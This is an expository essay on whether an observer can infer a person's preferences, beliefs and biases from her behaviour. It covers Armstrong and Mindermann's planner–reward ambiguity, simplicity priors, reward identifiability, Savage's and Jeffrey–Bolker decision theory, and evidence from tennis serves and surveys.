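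Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help either. Penalising slow programs would count against the greedy planner, which reruns the whole policy for each action it evaluates, but a planner with access to the reward function's code could detect the policy inside it and run that policy just once. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone would favour the indifferent pair, which has the simplest reward function possible. Limiting only the planner's complexity would favour the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would still allow a mixture, such as a woman who is indifferent on weekdays and greedy at weekends.

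### Is the sensible pair any longer?

The argument so far proves that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum, but not that the sensible pair is further away. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture the second claim and support it with mostly informal arguments. They say it is hard to do better because an exact definition of a sensible pair would probably already solve the problem.

Their first argument is that a sensible pair has to include a lot of detail about people's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A sensible pair has to specify the strength of this bias for each person and product, and imply that it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. One can calculate from such a pair how far a person falls short of her best option in every situation. This calculation is trivial with the degenerate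 pairs, because the woman never falls short if she is indifferent or greedy, and always falls short by the same amount if she is anti-greedy.

They also argue that her policy doesn't determine these details, because people disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In experiments on the Allais paradox, which involves two choices between gambles that often lead people to violate expected utility theory, participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A sensible pair would therefore contain information about whoever judged it sensible. Finally, people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour.

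The draft that the NeurIPS reviewer read assumed a version of this claim. The reviewer objected that the assumption was strong and unjustified, but later found the authors' explanation convincing.

Armstrong's *Preferences and biases, the information argument* restates the argument more briefly, saying that a person's preferences and biases together contain more information than her full policy, so the policy cannot determine them. *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) illustrates this with someone who bids for milk or dark chocolate in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, so her best strategy is to bid exactly what the chocolate is worth to her. Suppose she bids more for milk chocolate. She may prefer it, or she may prefer dark chocolate and have a bias that reverses her bids. Recording which chocolate she bids more for takes one bit,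 and recording which explanation is right takes another.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replies that something can contain more information than a policy without taking more bits to describe. For example, the rule "start at seven and keep adding seven" is much shorter than a list of the first 1,000 numbers in the series, yet it also determines the 1,001st. Similarly, the shortest program for a woman's policy might work by applying a realistic planner to her real reward function. The sensible pair would then be the simplest, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer because their programs would contain the sensible pair plus extra instructions.

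Armstrong answers with an analogy to compressed files. A file that unpacks into a picture plus another, complicated picture should be larger than a file that unpacks into the first picture alone. He accepts that this fails if the second picture follows from the first in some simple way. Biases might similarly follow from a policy, but he thinks someone would probably have found out how if they did.

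Nobody has written a short program for a human policy of any kind, so the failure to find one that contains recognisable preferences is only weak evidence for the conjecture. Kokotajlo has not shown that the shortest program would contain them either, and he suspects that Occam's razor is insufficient, though for other reasons.

### Would the same argument undermine physics?

Kokotajlo also objects that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe by combining initial conditions with laws that produce everything that happens later. This explanation has degenerate rivals too. In one, the universe began as an empty void, and a single law makes everything in history happen exactly as it did. In another, the initial conditions contained all of history, and the laws do nothing. If we know the true laws and conditions, we can construct these rivals with a few extra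 instructions. By the same argument, then, simplicity could not help physicists find the true laws, but most people think it can.

The degenerate rivals would also be bad guides to action. Kokotajlo asks what would have happened if someone had posted nuclear launch codes on the internet. A physicist would answer by changing the conditions and applying the same laws. But if the only law is that history happens exactly as it did, posting the codes would have made no difference.

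Rohin Shah, who led the earlier attempt to learn people's biases with neural networks, accepts part of this comparison. He thinks simplicity is enough to predict both people and particles, but probably not enough to find the right division into laws and conditions, or into planner and reward function. There may be many divisions of similar length, and he sees little reason to expect the right one to be the shortest. If simplicity did find the right division in physics, he would expect the reason to be that the universe really runs on simple laws that hold under all conditions. But he would be astonished if people really had a reward function in their heads that they were trying to maximise.

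Kokotajlo replies that the lengths are similar but not equal. Adding a pointless twist to any theory always makes it slightly longer. If the existence of these slightly longer alternatives were a reason to distrust simplicity, it would be a reason to distrust it in every science.

Armstrong thinks a physicist who could predict everything, including the results of experiments nobody performs, would have nothing left to do, but an observer who could predict everything a woman would do in any situation would have only her policy, and would still have to divide it into a planner and a reward function. He doesn't regard this division as a natural fact about the world. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he compares it to Dennett's intentional stance, but allows the observer to attribute preferences to something without assuming it pursues them rationally.

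*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts this problem with choosing between general relativity and a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No evidence could change the relative probability of those two theories, but in practice this doesn't matter, because an engineer could use either one. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also make identical predictions, but a helper might do very different things depending on which one it acted on. For example, a man drinks coffee every morning and has never taken heroin. Perhaps he would rather not need coffee, and drinks it only because he can't wake up without it. Or perhaps his mistake is avoiding heroin, since he would want more of it once he had tried it. With a suitable planner, either account fits everything he would do.

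The laws of physics apply at every moment, so a record of the universe contains countless examples of the same laws acting under different conditions. A person's planner also produces a decision in every situation, but an observer only ever sees it work with one reward function. The observer therefore has much less evidence than a physicist does.

Kokotajlo's best example is a man who claims to care about the poor but donates little, does so publicly and chooses ineffective charities. Many of us would believe that he wants people to think he cares, which is a simpler explanation than saying that he does care and attributing each of these facts to a separate bias. Simplicity does seem to help us infer preferences here. But both explanations assume that the man pursues what he wants in a fairly normal way, so the example shows only that simplicity can help after we have excluded the degenerate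 planners.

### How much is a few bits worth?

Armstrong and Mindermann say that two pairs have "comparable complexity" if their lengths differ by at most c bits. Such a difference may still matter. Under a *simplicity prior*, each bit by which one pair is shorter doubles the initial odds in its favour, so a difference of c bits gives odds of 2^c to 1. Ten bits give odds of about 1,000 to 1, and 30 bits about a billion to 1, even if both programs are a million bits long.

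If one pair is 30 bits longer than another, the prior almost completely rules out the longer one. The theorem about the degenerate pairs allows the sensible pair to be 30 bits shorter than all three of them, or 30 bits longer than one of them. Nobody knows how to calculate the difference, and it could change with the programming language.

The number of wrong pairs also matters. The NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that the number of pairs that count as "among the simplest" can grow exponentially with the allowed difference in complexity. A thousand wrong pairs, each ten bits longer than the sensible pair, together have almost as much probability as the sensible pair.

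More data would not change these odds, because all the pairs make the same predictions. By contrast, when biases are compared by description length, a bias that corrects some predictions saves more bits as the data grows.

A simplicity prior is least useful against a fourth rival, which exists for every compatible pair. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define a planner −p, which does with a reward function what p would do with its negative. Applying −p to −R therefore reverses the sign twice and gives the original policy:

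−p(−R) = p(R) = π

For the woman who buys salad, the flipped reward function assigns −6 to cake and −10 to the effects of salad. The flipped planner chooses whatever has the lowest discounted value, so it picks salad in the morning (−3.33, compared with −3 for cake) and cake in the evening (−6, compared with −5 for salad). Her behaviour is the same, but a helper who had to serve her one of the two would now serve cake.

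The double negation adds few bits, and perhaps none. Choosing the lowest number takes about as much code as choosing the highest, and reversing every sign in a list of signed numbers doesn't change its length. If the lengths are equal, the observer has even odds between what the woman wants and its exact opposite. The odds are 32 to 1 in favour of the sensible pair in a language where finding the lowest number takes five more bits, and 32 to 1 against it in a language where finding the highest takes five more. These odds depend on the choice of language and are not evidence about the woman.

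It is also unclear why the simpler explanation should be the true one. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) finds no serious basis for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and examines whether choosing by simplicity leads to good decisions. A simplicity prior does not account for the consequences of a wrong choice, which here could lead a helper to give someone the outcomes they least want.

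An observer could try to exclude the flipped pair by assuming that people usually satisfy their own preferences better than random choices would, but this fails in the salad example. Under the sensible reward function, choosing dinner at random would score 8 on average, while the woman scores 6. Under the flipped one, random choice scores −8 and she scores −6, so the assumption favours the flipped pair. It works better when the observer applies it to her whole policy, because someone who wanted the opposite of what people usually want would be unlikely to look both ways so reliably before crossing the road.

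The assumption can be stated briefly, but her behaviour cannot justify it. Armstrong says that two bits of extra information would be enough to exclude the three degenerate pairs, but that others almost as strange would then take their place. He thinks anyone who kept excluding them would end up specifying the sensible pair by hand. He and Mindermann hope instead to find a small set of normative assumptions, which would have to come from somewhere other than observed behaviour.

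### What stays ambiguous when the planner is known

Even an observer who knows exactly how someone plans usually can't identify a unique reward function from their behaviour. But many of the differences between the reward functions that fit are harmless. If a perfectly rational woman always chooses the café over staying at home, multiplying all her rewards by ten doesn't change what she does or what a helper should do for her.

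*Potential shaping* is a less obvious change that makes no difference. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), the potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ into

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the exponential discount factor. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a park has a potential of 10, while everywhere else has a potential of 0. The woman now gets an extra 9 for entering the park and loses 10 when she leaves. If she leaves one step later, the loss is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 at the time she enters, so the two cancel out. If she stays, she loses 1 at every step, and these losses also add up to 9 after discounting. An observer therefore can't tell whether she loves arriving at the park and hates leaving it, or doesn't care about either. But he doesn't need to know, because the best plans are the same.

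In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out exactly which differences between reward functions an observer can never detect, even with unlimited data. A perfectly rational person's policy fits any reward function under which the same actions are best. A softmax chooser's policy also reveals how much better one action is than another, as in the last section, but an observer still can't determine potential shaping or how she values the different possible results of the same action.

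This second uncertainty can matter if the world changes. Suppose a woman takes a bus that is on time half the time. Being on time could be worth 10 to her and being late 0, both could be worth 5, or being on time could be worth 1,000 and being late −990. The bus is worth 5 on average in each case, so she behaves the same way. If the bus becomes punctual 90% of the time, the three averages become 9, 5 and 801. Skalse and colleagues prove that the learned reward function can be wrong by any amount for any action whose possible results become more or less likely. The proof requires rewards to depend on what happens after the action, as they do here.

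An observer who knew how she planned could reduce this uncertainty by watching her under both timetables. Without that knowledge, watching her under the second timetable would not help him, because her complete policy includes what she would do under every timetable, and all four rivals to the sensible pair reproduce it. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore treat the ambiguity that comes from irrationality as separate from the kinds that researchers already knew about in rational agents.

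Skalse and Abate show that a known bias can also leave a more harmful ambiguity than rationality does. Suppose a woman decides on Friday whether to go to a party or stay at home, and staying at home is worth 6 to her. The party might be worth 5 on Friday and have no effect on Saturday, or it might be worth −5 on Friday, because she is shy, and 20 on Saturday, because she is glad she went. With a k of 1, she halves the value of anything a day away, so on Friday the second party is also worth −5 + 20/2 = 5 to her. If she chooses by softmax with an α of 1, she goes 27% of the time in both cases. A helper who cares equally about both days values the first party at 5 and the second at 15, so he would advise her to stay at home in the first case and to go in the second.

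The observer may not be able to find out by watching whether she buys a ticket on Thursday, because he may not know how she feels about buying tickets. On Thursday, the first party is worth 5/2 = 2.5 to her and the second is worth −5/2 + 20/3 = 4.17. If she dislikes buying a ticket by 1.67 more in the second case, she behaves the same way in both cases on Thursday too.

If the woman discounted exponentially, the helper could avoid this problem by discounting as she does, because the same plan would then be best under every remaining reward function. But she divides the value of anything one day away by two and anything two days away by three. A helper who halves value for each day's delay agrees with her about tomorrow, but divides the value of anything two days away by four. Skalse and Abate prove that for any discounting that isn't exponential, there are settings in which no amount of behaviour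 determines what an exponential discounter with the same reward function should do. A helper can therefore know exactly how someone gives in to temptation and still not know which plan would be best for her if she didn't.

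## Can beliefs be separated from preferences, even in a rational agent?

Suppose a woman has consistent preferences, updates her beliefs correctly and always chooses the best available plan. An observer who knows this can rule out the indifferent and greedy planners that Armstrong and Mindermann described. But he may still be unable to separate her beliefs from her preferences, because her choices depend on her probabilities multiplied by her utilities, and many pairs of probabilities and utilities have the same product.

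### Two women and an umbrella

Savage tried to work out both from a person's preferences. As Broome explains in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (1990), Savage's theory starts from a table. Each column is a *state of nature*, such as rain or sun, each row is something the person can choose, and each cell contains the outcome. Suppose the utility of an outcome can depend on the state in which it occurs. Nora and Vera are each deciding whether to take an umbrella:

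| | Nora, rain | Nora, sun | Vera, rain | Vera, sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Utility of taking an umbrella | 6 | 4 | 3.75 | 10 |
| Utility of leaving it at home | 0 | 8 | 0 | 20 |

For both women, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has an expected utility of 4. Vera's utilities are Nora's multiplied by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 in rain and by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 in sun. These factors cancel the difference in probabilities, so the two women would also agree about every other choice that depends on the weather.

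Watching Nora and Vera react to news doesn't help much. Suppose the sky turns grey, which is twice as likely before rain as before sun. Nora's probability of rain rises to 67% and Vera's to 89%. Taking the umbrella is now worth 5.33 to Nora and 4.44 to Vera, and leaving it is worth 2.67 and 2.22. All of Vera's values are five-sixths of Nora's, so they still rank everything in the same order. If they chose by softmax with an α of 1, both would have taken the umbrella 73% of the time before the sky turned grey, and now Nora would take it 94% of the time and Vera 90%. An observer could use this difference only if he knew that α had stayed the same.

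A helper who knows more about the weather than Nora and Vera do would have to treat them differently. If the chance of rain is really 50%, Nora is right to take her umbrella, but the helper should tell Vera to leave hers at home, because taking it is worth 6.88 to her and leaving it is worth 10. Once it is raining, he can hand either woman an umbrella without knowing which one she is.

### Is ten dollars worth the same in the rain?

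Savage's theory excludes Vera's utilities. His postulates require a person to rank prizes in the same order in every state. He then represents her preferences with a utility function that gives each prize the same number in every state, which economists call *state-independent utility*. With that restriction, only one set of probabilities fits her preferences. An observer can test whether she thinks rain and sun are equally likely by offering her a choice between $10 if it rains and $10 if it is sunny. If she is indifferent, she must give each a probability of 50%. Another of Savage's postulates requires the test to give the same answer whatever prizes the observer uses.

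But someone can rank prizes in the same order in every state and still value them more in some states than in others. Vera also prefers $20 to $10 in any weather. She is also indifferent between the two bets, because $10 is worth four times as much to her in the sun. For this reason, the economist Edi Karni, and the statisticians and philosophers Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, have criticised state-independent utility as a convention. It selects one representation of a person's preferences, but those preferences don't show that it is the true one.

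The beliefs an observer infers from a person's bets can depend on the prize. Suppose people can resell a taxi voucher for $4 when it rains and $1 when it is sunny, and a woman is indifferent between a bet that pays $10 if it rains and one that pays $10 if it is sunny. If the observer assumes that a dollar is always worth the same to her, he concludes that she gives rain a probability of 50%. If the bets pay in vouchers instead, she values one voucher in the rain as much as four in the sun. If he assumes that a voucher is always worth the same to her, he concludes that she gives rain a probability of 80%.

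Savage's postulates hold if only dollars or only vouchers count as prizes. They fail if both count, because the agent prefers a voucher to $2 when it rains and $2 to a voucher when it's sunny. The observer can't tell from her choices which of the two has the same utility in rain and sun.

Assuming a constant utility for dollars is reasonable for small sums and events that don't affect how useful money is, but much less so for insurance. Suppose a contract that pays $100 if the stock market crashes sells for $30, ignoring interest. Traders would call 30% the *risk-neutral probability* of a crash. Investors may believe that a crash has a 30% chance, or they may believe it has a 20% chance and value a dollar about 1.7 times as much after a crash, when they have fewer dollars.

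### Preferences about what is true

Broome describes a more basic objection to Savage's table, that the value of an outcome also depends on beliefs. One of Savage's outcomes is a refreshing swim with friends. How much someone wants the swim depends on how likely she thinks she is to get cramp, and how bad cramp would be depends on how likely she thinks it would be to make her drown. Broome considers the objection strong but not conclusive, because outcomes could be complete descriptions of how the world might turn out.

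Some economists want governments to respect people's preferences in public decisions without also relying on people's beliefs. That requires outcomes whose value doesn't depend on belief.

Savage's theory also requires people to rank gambles that could never take place, such as one in which tomorrow's weather will be fine if a coin lands heads. A coin toss can't control the weather, so a person has to imagine a world where it can.

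The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a theory that avoids both problems, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms. In the *Jeffrey–Bolker theory*, a person ranks propositions, such as "I have a swim" or "I get cramp", roughly by how glad she would be to learn that they were true. Every proposition has both a probability and a utility. If A and B can't both be true, then

U(A or B) = (P(A) × U(A) + P(B) × U(B)) / (P(A) + P(B))

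so the utility of "A or B" is the average of the two utilities, weighted by how likely each is. Bolker also assumes that any proposition can be divided into more specific ones. A swim can be a swim with or without cramp, and so on without end, so no proposition has a utility that is independent of beliefs.

This ranking can differ from a ranking of choices. In an example Broome discusses, a woman and her twin each choose whether to be nice or nasty. If both are nice, each gets 5, and if both are nasty, each gets 1. If only one is nasty, she gets 0 and the other gets 7. Suppose the woman is 90% sure that her twin will act as she does. Learning that she will be nice is then worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to her, and learning that she will be nasty is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But she gets more by being nasty whatever her twin does, and most people think a self-interested person should choose to be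 nasty.

Broome concludes that Jeffrey's theory is more convincing as an account of how good possibilities are than of what to do. An observer who sees someone being nasty would therefore be wrong to infer that she would rather hear that she is being nasty.

### The same preferences with different probabilities

Bolker proved that a person's ranking of propositions usually fits more than one set of probabilities. If P and U represent her preferences, so do

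P′ = P × (cU + d) and U′ = (aU + b) / (cU + d)

for any numbers a, b, c and d that meet three conditions. Here U₀ is her overall expected utility, averaged over everything that might be true:

- ad − bc > 0, which keeps better propositions above worse ones.
- cU₀ + d = 1, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1.
- cU + d > 0 for every proposition she ranks, which rules out zero and negative probabilities.

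Multiplying the two formulas gives P′ × U′ = P × (aU + b). Both P′ and P′ × U′ are weighted sums of P and P × U. If propositions A and B can't both be true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B), and P × U adds in the same way. P′ and P′ × U′ therefore do too, so the averaging rule still holds.

Suppose Iris gives the café a 50% chance of being open, with a utility of 1 if it is open and −1 if it is closed. Her overall expected utility is 0. Setting a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1 meets the conditions and turns Iris into Joan:

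| | Probability that the café is open | Utility if it is open | Utility if it is closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 50% | 1 | −1 |
| Joan | 0.5 × 1.5 = 75% | 1/1.5 = 0.67 | −1/0.5 = −2 |

Both women have an overall expected utility of 0, and they rank every proposition about the café in the same order. Joan is more hopeful than Iris that the café is open, but she would also be more disappointed to find it closed. If every possibility has a utility from −1 to 1, c can be anything between −1 and 1, and the probability that the café is open can be anything between 0% and 100%. At c = 0.98, that probability is 99%, and the utilities are 0.51 if the café is open and −50 if it is closed.

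The change is easier to see in a diagram where each proposition is an arrow from a common starting point. Each arrow extends to the right by the proposition's probability, and its height is that probability times the proposition's utility. The arrow's slope is therefore the utility, so steeper upward arrows represent better news. To combine two propositions that can't both be true, we place their arrows end to end.

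Iris's arrow for "open" ends 0.5 to the right and 0.5 up, and her arrow for "closed" ends 0.5 to the right and 0.5 down. Joan's arrows have the same heights, but each tip is shifted sideways by half its height, so "open" ends 0.75 to the right and "closed" only 0.25. The arrows still combine in the same way, and their order from steepest up to steepest down is unchanged. Other values of a, b, c and d stretch, slant or rotate the whole diagram. All these diagrams represent the same preferences as long as the diagram isn't flipped over and every arrow still points to the right. Probability is therefore one of several directions in which an observer could measure the arrows.

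The ambiguity affects only propositions that would be good or bad news to the agent. If Iris has no stake in a coin toss, learning that it landed heads is worth 0 to her, and she and Joan both give heads a probability of 50%.

It can also create strange links between a person's actions and the world, because Jeffrey's theory gives probabilities to her actions as well. Suppose a woman gives a 25% chance to each combination of rain or sun with taking or leaving her umbrella. Her utilities are 1 for having it in rain, 0 for having it in sun, −2 for being without it in rain and 1 for being without it in sun. With c = 0.4, and the other numbers as before, the chance of rain becomes 58% if she takes the umbrella and 12.5% if she doesn't. An observer who is sure she sees no connection between her umbrella and the weather can reject this description. In this example, only c = 0 keeps the two independent.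 But he can't assume independence in every case, since the woman with the twin does regard her own action as evidence of what her twin will do.

### What would fix the probabilities?

One answer is that utilities may have no upper or lower limit. With c = 0.5 and d = 1, a possibility with a utility of −3 would get a negative probability, which would rule out Joan. If c is positive, it must be closer to 0 the worse the worst possibility is. The best possibility limits negative values of c in the same way. If utilities have no limit in either direction, c must be 0, and the probabilities are unique.

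Savage's theory can't allow unbounded utilities, because someone could combine the prizes into a gamble with infinite expected utility. Jeffrey's theory can, because it doesn't let anyone assign arbitrary probabilities to prizes. But Broome points out that nobody has given a clear account of what makes preferences unbounded. Having no best and no worst possibility is necessary but not sufficient. Also, no finite set of choices could show that a person's utilities are unbounded.

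Even wide limits on utilities help pin down everyday beliefs. Suppose Iris's utilities run from −1,000 to 1,000 and her overall expected utility is still 0. Then c must lie between −0.001 and 0.001, and her probability that the café is open can vary only from 49.95% to 50.05%. The ambiguity remains large for disasters. If she gives a 1% chance to something with a utility of −900, that chance can range from 0.1% to 1.9% across equivalent descriptions.

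The philosophers James Joyce and Edward Elliott have proposed using comparative confidence as evidence about belief that doesn't come from preferences. An observer would need to know which of two propositions a person thinks is more likely, as well as which she prefers. Iris thinks the café is as likely to be open as a coin is to land heads, while Joan thinks it is more likely, so this one comparison distinguishes them.

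Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, adds more preferences instead. His agents also rank *conditional prospects*, such as "if the café is open, I get the good table". The value of such a prospect is the probability of the condition times the improvement it would bring if the condition held:

V(if A, then B) = P(A) × (U(A and B) − U(A))

Suppose that if the café is open, Iris is equally likely to get a good table, with a utility of 1.5, or a bad one, with a utility of 0.5. If it is closed, she is equally likely to meet a friend on the way home, with a utility of −0.5, or to meet nobody, with a utility of −1.5. "If it is open, I get the good table" and "if it is closed, I meet a friend" are each worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to Iris, so she is indifferent between them. Under the same transformation as before, the table is worth 0.75 × 0.19 = 0.14 to Joan and the friend is worth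 0.25 × 1.33 = 0.33, so Joan prefers the friend.

Bradley proves that preferences over a rich enough set of such prospects determine a person's probabilities uniquely, and her utilities except for their scale. He doesn't assume that a prize is worth the same in every state. He shows that Savage's and Jeffrey's theories each cover part of this set. Nora and Vera make the same choices, but Nora would rather learn that she will be carrying an umbrella in the rain than in the sun, and Vera has the reverse preference. Iris and Joan agree about such news but disagree about conditional prospects. Bradley's theory includes both kinds of preference, so it distinguishes Nora from Vera and Iris from Joan.

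The proof needs some demanding assumptions, including that some further circumstance could always make up for the difference in value between two prospects, however large. Bradley accepts that this is a strong condition but regards it as a technical convenience. He also acknowledges that choices reflect attitudes to conditional prospects only indirectly, which is a greater problem for an observer. For example, nobody can offer Nora a choice between rain and sun. The theory therefore shows that her preferences contain enough information to separate her beliefs from her utilities, but not that her behaviour does.

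### Choices that unfold over time

Sequences of choices add another unknown. Rawat and Rust treat a policy as the joint result of three things:

π = f(γ, R, T)

Here γ is the person's discount factor, R is her reward function and T contains her beliefs about where each action will lead. Suppose a man takes a pill that has a reward of −1 now and may improve his health in a year. If he values better health at 4, gives the pill a 50% chance of working and has a γ of 0.9, taking it is worth −1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.8. It is also worth 0.8 if he is less patient but more hopeful, with a γ of 0.6 and a 75% chance that the pill works, or if he has a γ of 0.9, is 90% sure that it works and values better health at only 2.22.

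Observing the agent in more situations doesn't generally solve this. With three states and two actions, a complete policy contains only three independent probabilities, one for each state. From these, the observer has to infer one discount factor, six rewards and twelve probabilities for what follows each action.

Economists usually reduce the number of unknowns by assuming *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs about what follows each action match what actually tends to follow it. An observer can then estimate T from records of what happened. He often assumes a value for γ too, although it can sometimes be estimated if he restricts the possible rewards. He still needs to know the reward for one action in every state, which Rawat and Rust call an *anchor action*. The number of unknown rewards then equals the number of independent choice probabilities, and he can calculate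 the rewards in three steps:

1. Use the choice probabilities to find how much more each action is worth than the anchor action.
2. Use the anchor's known reward to find the total value of every action.
3. Subtract the discounted value of what the person expects to follow. What remains is the immediate reward.

Suppose that each evening a woman either reads the next chapter of a serial or gives it up for good. She reads 88% of the time, her α is 1 and her γ is 0.9. The observer assumes that giving up is worth 0, so reading must be worth ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2, including the chance to choose again tomorrow. If her choices vary because of passing tastes, as in the economic interpretation of softmax, that chance is worth ln(e² + e⁰) ≈ 2.13. If she is also sure that there will be another chapter, the reward for reading tonight's chapter is 2 − 0.9 × 2.13 ≈ 0.09.

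Other assumptions fit the same 88% but give different rewards. They also give different predictions if the publisher announces that tonight's chapter is the last and she believes it:

| What the observer assumes | Reward for reading a chapter | Chance that she reads the last chapter |
|---|---|---|
| She is sure there will be another chapter, and giving up is worth 0 | 0.09 | 52% |
| She thinks each chapter has a 50% chance of being the last, and giving up is worth 0 | 1.04 | 74% |
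| She is sure there will be another chapter, and breaking the habit gives her a satisfaction worth 1 | 0.19 | 31% |

If the serial has always continued, an observer who assumes rational expectations will choose 0.09 as the reward for reading, even if the reader has worried every night that the story would stop. This estimate also depends on how the observer interprets softmax. If the reader's choices vary because of errors rather than tastes, tomorrow's choice is worth only 0.88 × 2 = 1.76, and the reward for reading is 0.41 instead of 0.09.

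Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong anchor can produce wrong rewards and wrong predictions even when the model fits the observed behaviour perfectly. They cite a proof that an observer doesn't need an anchor if he watches the same person in two environments that differ enough in what follows each action. This determines the rewards except for a constant. The publisher's announcement creates such a second environment, but the observer still has to know what she believes in both. If she suspects the announcement is a publicity stunt, he will misread her again.

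Some newer methods of inverse planning have no explicit model of the person's beliefs and use only records of what she did and what happened next. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still rely on rational expectations, because they treat what happened as what she expected.

These assumptions can work well enough for prediction. Rawat and Rust cite two cases in which researchers fitted a model to the control group in a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group would behave. Accurate predictions like these support the assumptions taken together, for the change the researchers tested. They don't show that the beliefs and the rewards are each correct, because errors in one can offset errors in the other.

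### When the goal is known

Conversely, an observer who knows a person's reward function can infer her beliefs from her choices, as Reddy and colleagues did with players of Lunar Lander. Sport is a good place to try this, because we can reasonably assume that professionals want to win.

Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, studied how leading players choose between serving to the receiver's left, right or body. They assumed that the server gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. A server who mixes directions optimally should be equally likely to win with each, because otherwise she could gain by using the better one more often. They found that the chances were often unequal. They calculated the best direction for every score, assuming that the receiver's behaviour stayed the same. With these serves, the average chance of winning a service game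 across ten pairings of elite men would rise from about 80% to 90%. For Rafael Nadal serving to Novak Djokovic, it would rise from 71% to 92%.

To explain the difference, Anderson and colleagues estimated what the servers believed about two things: how likely a serve in each direction was to land in, and how likely they were to win the point if it did. They looked for beliefs that would make the actual serves sensible and would also fit the results of the points as well as possible. They did this separately for servers who plan for the whole game, for the current point and for the current serve. The inferred beliefs depended heavily on how far ahead they assumed the server was planning:

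| Server and receiver | Games the server won | Chance of winning implied by his beliefs, if he plans for the point | The same, if he plans for the whole game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Federer | 79% | 81% | 64% |
| Agassi to Sampras | 87% | 85% | 72% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 83% | 85% | 80% |

If Nadal was planning for the whole game, he must have been very pessimistic about his serve against Roger Federer, but if he was planning one point at a time, his beliefs about his overall chances were roughly right. Planning for the whole game best explained only one pairing, Djokovic serving to Nadal, while planning for the point best explained four. So even an observer who knows exactly what someone wants needs the right model of planning to infer what that person believes.

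Anderson and colleagues conclude that the servers' main mistake is what they believe about which serves work, and that they choose well given those beliefs. They calculate that a server with accurate beliefs who planned only for the current point would win a share of games within about one percentage point of the best possible, so short-sighted planning can't explain much of the shortfall.

There are reasons to be cautious about the size of that loss. The researchers don't advise players to adopt the calculated strategy, because receivers would eventually notice the pattern and adapt. Much of the evidence also depends on allowing a serve's success to vary with the directions of earlier serves. Without this assumption, the researchers could reject equal chances of winning the point for only two of the ten pairings. For most pairings, they found no clear evidence that earlier serves affected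 success. However, they also tested the strategies against many slightly different sets of success rates and found that errors in their estimates were unlikely to explain the gains.

College tennis players came closer to the best strategy in an experiment on a related decision, how near the lines to aim their serves. *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026) compares the targets players named with where their serves were centred and with the best target for each player, given the player's accuracy. The players named targets that were too aggressive, but their serves were centred further inside the court, much closer to the best targets. An observer who relied on what the players said would have thought them more reckless than they were.

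The conclusion about professionals' beliefs also assumes that they want only to win the game. A server might be saving energy, or hiding his best serve until a more important point. An observer who instead assumed that the server's beliefs were accurate would have to attribute all the lost games to motives like these. For Nadal's serves to Djokovic, the motives would have to be strong enough to make him give up about one game in five.

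## What evidence beyond choices could separate preferences from mistakes?

Anderson and colleagues worked out what tennis players believed about their serves by assuming that the players wanted only to win. An observer could instead ask the players what they believe. Observers can also time people's decisions, change a task to remove one possible cause of their behaviour, or study the brain. These methods can supply evidence that choices don't contain, but each needs its own assumption about how that evidence relates to what the person wants.

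### Asking people what they expect

In "Measuring Expectations" (2004), Charles Manski argued that surveys should ask people for probabilities, because the same choices often fit several combinations of beliefs and preferences. In the ultimatum game, one of his examples, one player proposes how to split money and the other either accepts or leaves them both with nothing. Suppose a woman has $10 to split and offers $5, which she is sure the other player will accept. If she thinks an offer of $2 has a 50% chance of being accepted, it would earn her $4 on average, so offering half is the selfish choice. If she thinks it has a 90% chance, it would earn her $7.20 on average, so she is giving up $2.20 to be fair. Asking her how likely the other player is to accept $2 separates these explanations.

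The same kind of question would distinguish Iris from Joan, who rank every piece of news about the café in the same order but differ on how likely the café is to be open. It would also show whether the woman reading the serial expects another chapter.

The probabilities people report in surveys do contain information. The Health and Retirement Study, a large American survey, asks people for the chance that they will live to 75, and those who give higher chances have tended to live longer. But people often answer "50%" to such questions, and Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin found that many who do mean they have no idea.

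This method assumes that people use the probability they report when they choose. The college tennis players named more aggressive targets than they aimed at, so this assumption may not hold. Paying people for accuracy may encourage them to think harder, but it also makes the answer a bet, so the best answer can depend on what the reward is worth in each outcome. The woman whose taxi vouchers are worth four times as much in the rain could be given more vouchers the smaller the square of her error. If she thinks rain has a 50% chance, her best answer is then 80%.

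### Asking people what they regret

Knowing someone's beliefs doesn't show whether she is acting against her own preferences. The woman who buys salad and eats cake may know exactly how she will feel the next morning. An observer could ask her that morning whether she wishes she had eaten the salad.

In a comment on Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020), Sammy Martin suggests using such answers. He assumes that what people do and what they approve of come from the same preferences through partly different processes. If the woman eats cake but approves of eating salad, a bias must have affected her action, her approval or both. Martin thinks this could reduce how many assumptions an observer needs, but he accepts that someone would still have to specify what counts as a bias.

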